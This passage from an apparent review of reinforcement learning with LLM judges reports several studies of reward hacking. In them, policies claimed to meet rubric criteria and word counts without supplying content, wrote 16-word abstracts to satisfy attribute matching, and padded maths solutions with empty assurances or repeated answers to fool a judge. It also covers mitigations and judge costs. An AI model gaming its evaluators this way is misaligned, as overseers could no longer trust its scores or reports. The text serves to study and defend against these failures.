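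One question asked for the derivation of a probability distribution in physics. The policy's answer contained statements that the derivation was complete, that the text was at least 7,000 words long and that it met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it a perfect score. Another policy's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648. When the team had the judge regrade the flagged answers with instructions to give no credit for such claims, the first policy's average fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

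Before GRPO, the other policy wrote its own answers and learned, at every token, to match the probabilities of a larger model that could see the rubric. After GRPO, the search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading barely changed its average score. The SFT answers may have contained remarks about meeting the rubric, which GRPO then reinforced, but the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

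For their final comparison, Wang and colleagues required a GPT-4o mini judge to quote the passage that met each content criterion, and checked that the quotation occurred in the answer. Under these rules, the SFT recipe still scored 0.682 with a 3B model and 0.815 with a 7B model on the science questions, so the fall to 0.404 did not happen in every run.

A policy's output can also genuinely meet every criterion and still be useless. Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026), in *ACTG-ARL*, trained a model to write synthetic abstracts for biology papers from eight attributes, such as the research area and the organism. A language model extracted the attributes from each abstract, and the reward was the share that matched the originals. The policy learned to write very short summaries. One was a single 16-word sentence about memory in fruit flies that matched all eight attributes, whereas real abstracts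 in the dataset average about 300 tokens.

None of the eight attributes required the text to be an abstract. One of them was "No Specific Disease Mentioned", which a short text satisfies by leaving things out. As the reward rose, MAUVE, a measure of how closely a set of generated texts resembles real ones, fell sharply. Hu and colleagues prevented this by adding an SFT loss on the model's own best outputs from before reinforcement learning, with a weight that shrank during training. Yan and colleagues' translation models had also recovered when the loss included supervised training.

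Motwani and colleagues trained a 4B model to write stories, with a judge scoring each story against the whole of a fixed rubric. The reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the win rate against the untrained model fluctuated without steady improvement. The stories became more repetitive, and some contained non-English tokens in the middle of English sentences. Motwani and colleagues call these tokens reward hacking, but they give no count and don't show that the judge scored them favourably. The tokens could also be a side effect of the policy losing much of its variety.

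Training on one criterion, such as plot coherence, led to the usual over-optimisation. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined. The team therefore added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave the newest criterion half the total weight. They also replaced scores with comparisons, so a story's reward was the share of the other stories in its group that it beat. These rewards always average one half, so a policy can't push all of them towards the maximum.

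The resulting policy won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained model, against 57.5% for the one trained with fixed rubric scores. Three professional annotators preferred its stories to those of the untrained model 70.5% of the time. For stories, most of the benefit came from using comparisons in training, which reached 69.6% without introducing the criteria gradually. On HealthBench, most of the benefit came from introducing the criteria gradually.

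### Anchoring the judge with a few true answers

Including a reference answer in the judge's prompt should make empty claims easier to detect, because an answer that only claims to have a derivation looks different from a reference that contains one. The experiment by Shi et al. doesn't test this, because their judge labelled one fixed set of answers and the policy had no chance to learn the judge's weaknesses over many rounds.

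Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, did train against a judge for that long. Their policy, the base version of Qwen3 4B, solved grade-school maths problems from GSM8K. The same model was also the judge, and the reward was the logarithm of the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, almost exactly as it did for a policy rewarded with the true answers.

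With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward continued to rise. The solutions filled with empty assurances that the result was the only logical conclusion, or repeated the final answer many times. Averaging the verdicts of four different judge models didn't prevent the collapse, because the policy learned phrases that most of them accepted.

Putting the true answer in the judge's prompt for a small, fixed share of the problems did help. Accuracy remained stable when the judge had true answers for 10% of the problems, and declined only slightly when it had them for 1%. Rentschler and Roberts suggest that these problems anchor how the judge assesses correctness.

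The reward's logarithmic form may help to explain why so few true answers were enough. Suppose that when the judge cannot see the true answer, an empty assurance raises its probability of "Yes" from 0.90 to 0.99, a difference of 0.10 in the logarithm. When the judge can see the true answer, it might give a wrong solution a probability of 0.001 and a right one 0.99, a difference of 6.9. The training method subtracts the group mean but does not divide by the standard deviation, so the second difference has about 70 times as much influence. With these invented numbers, if the judge saw the true answer for one problem in 100, that problem would have about three quarters of the influence of the other 99 combined. Ordinary GRPO does divide by the standard deviation, which would remove much of this advantage, so the result may not carry over to it.

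If it did carry over to expert work, 10,000 prompts would need only 100 to 1,000 references, enough to anchor 1% to 10% of them. At the *GDPval* price of $361 each, these would cost $36,100 to $361,000, instead of $3.61 million for a reference for every prompt. However, a judge can hardly misread the one correct number that answers a maths problem, whereas an expert's report is only one of many good reports. Even with a reference, the open judges in the RefEval test disagreed with people on about one pair in five.

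### What a judge call costs

Judges cost far more to run than BLEU, and usually more than a reward model. The table converts Chang and colleagues' timings for BLEU and the reward model into dollars at Raghavendra and colleagues' rate of $1.75 per hour. The judge prices come from Banerjee and colleagues' helpfulness labels and Raghavendra and colleagues' maths labels, on the assumption that each answer takes part in one comparison. The last column is for a run the size of the one in *DeepSeekMath*.

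| Scorer | 1,000 answers | 9.2 million answers |
|---|---|---|
| SacreBLEU | $0.0004 | $4 |
| BLEU, version used in training | $0.002 | $21 |
| 8B reward model | $0.02 | $176 |
| Qwen3 32B judge, no reference | $0.16 | $1,450 |
| GPT-4o judge with a reference | $0.55 | $5,060 |

These figures come from different hardware, tasks and text lengths, and the GPT-4o price dates from February 2025, so only the large differences are reliable. A newer model isn't necessarily cheaper, since GPT-5.2 cost about $1 per 1,000 short comments in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*.

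Comparing answers in pairs raises the cost. Shi et al. needed 600,000 comparisons to label 300,000 answers. At the Qwen judge's price, that would cost about $190, or perhaps $50 with an 8B judge like theirs. Their references from DeepSeek-V3 cost about $40, and an 8B reward model could have scored all the answers for about $6. The story-writing method of Motwani et al. needs even more comparisons per answer. Eight stories form 28 pairs, so with 13 criteria, every prompt requires 364 comparisons by the end of training. A group of 64 answers would require more than 26,000, although a tournament that compares only some of the pairs could greatly reduce this.

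Rating each answer separately takes one call per answer, but it is less accurate than comparing two answers directly. When Shi et al. had the 11 open judges rate single answers from 1 to 5 with a reference, the ratings agreed with people on 73.6% of pairs, within a tenth of a point of direct comparison without a reference. A developer who already has references can therefore use them to make up for the lower accuracy of separate ratings.

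The source of the references mostly determines whether the judge's price matters. The judge can easily be the larger expense when references are generated at DeepSeek-V3's price, but its price hardly matters when experts write them, since one reference at $361 costs as much as having GPT-4o score about 650,000 answers.
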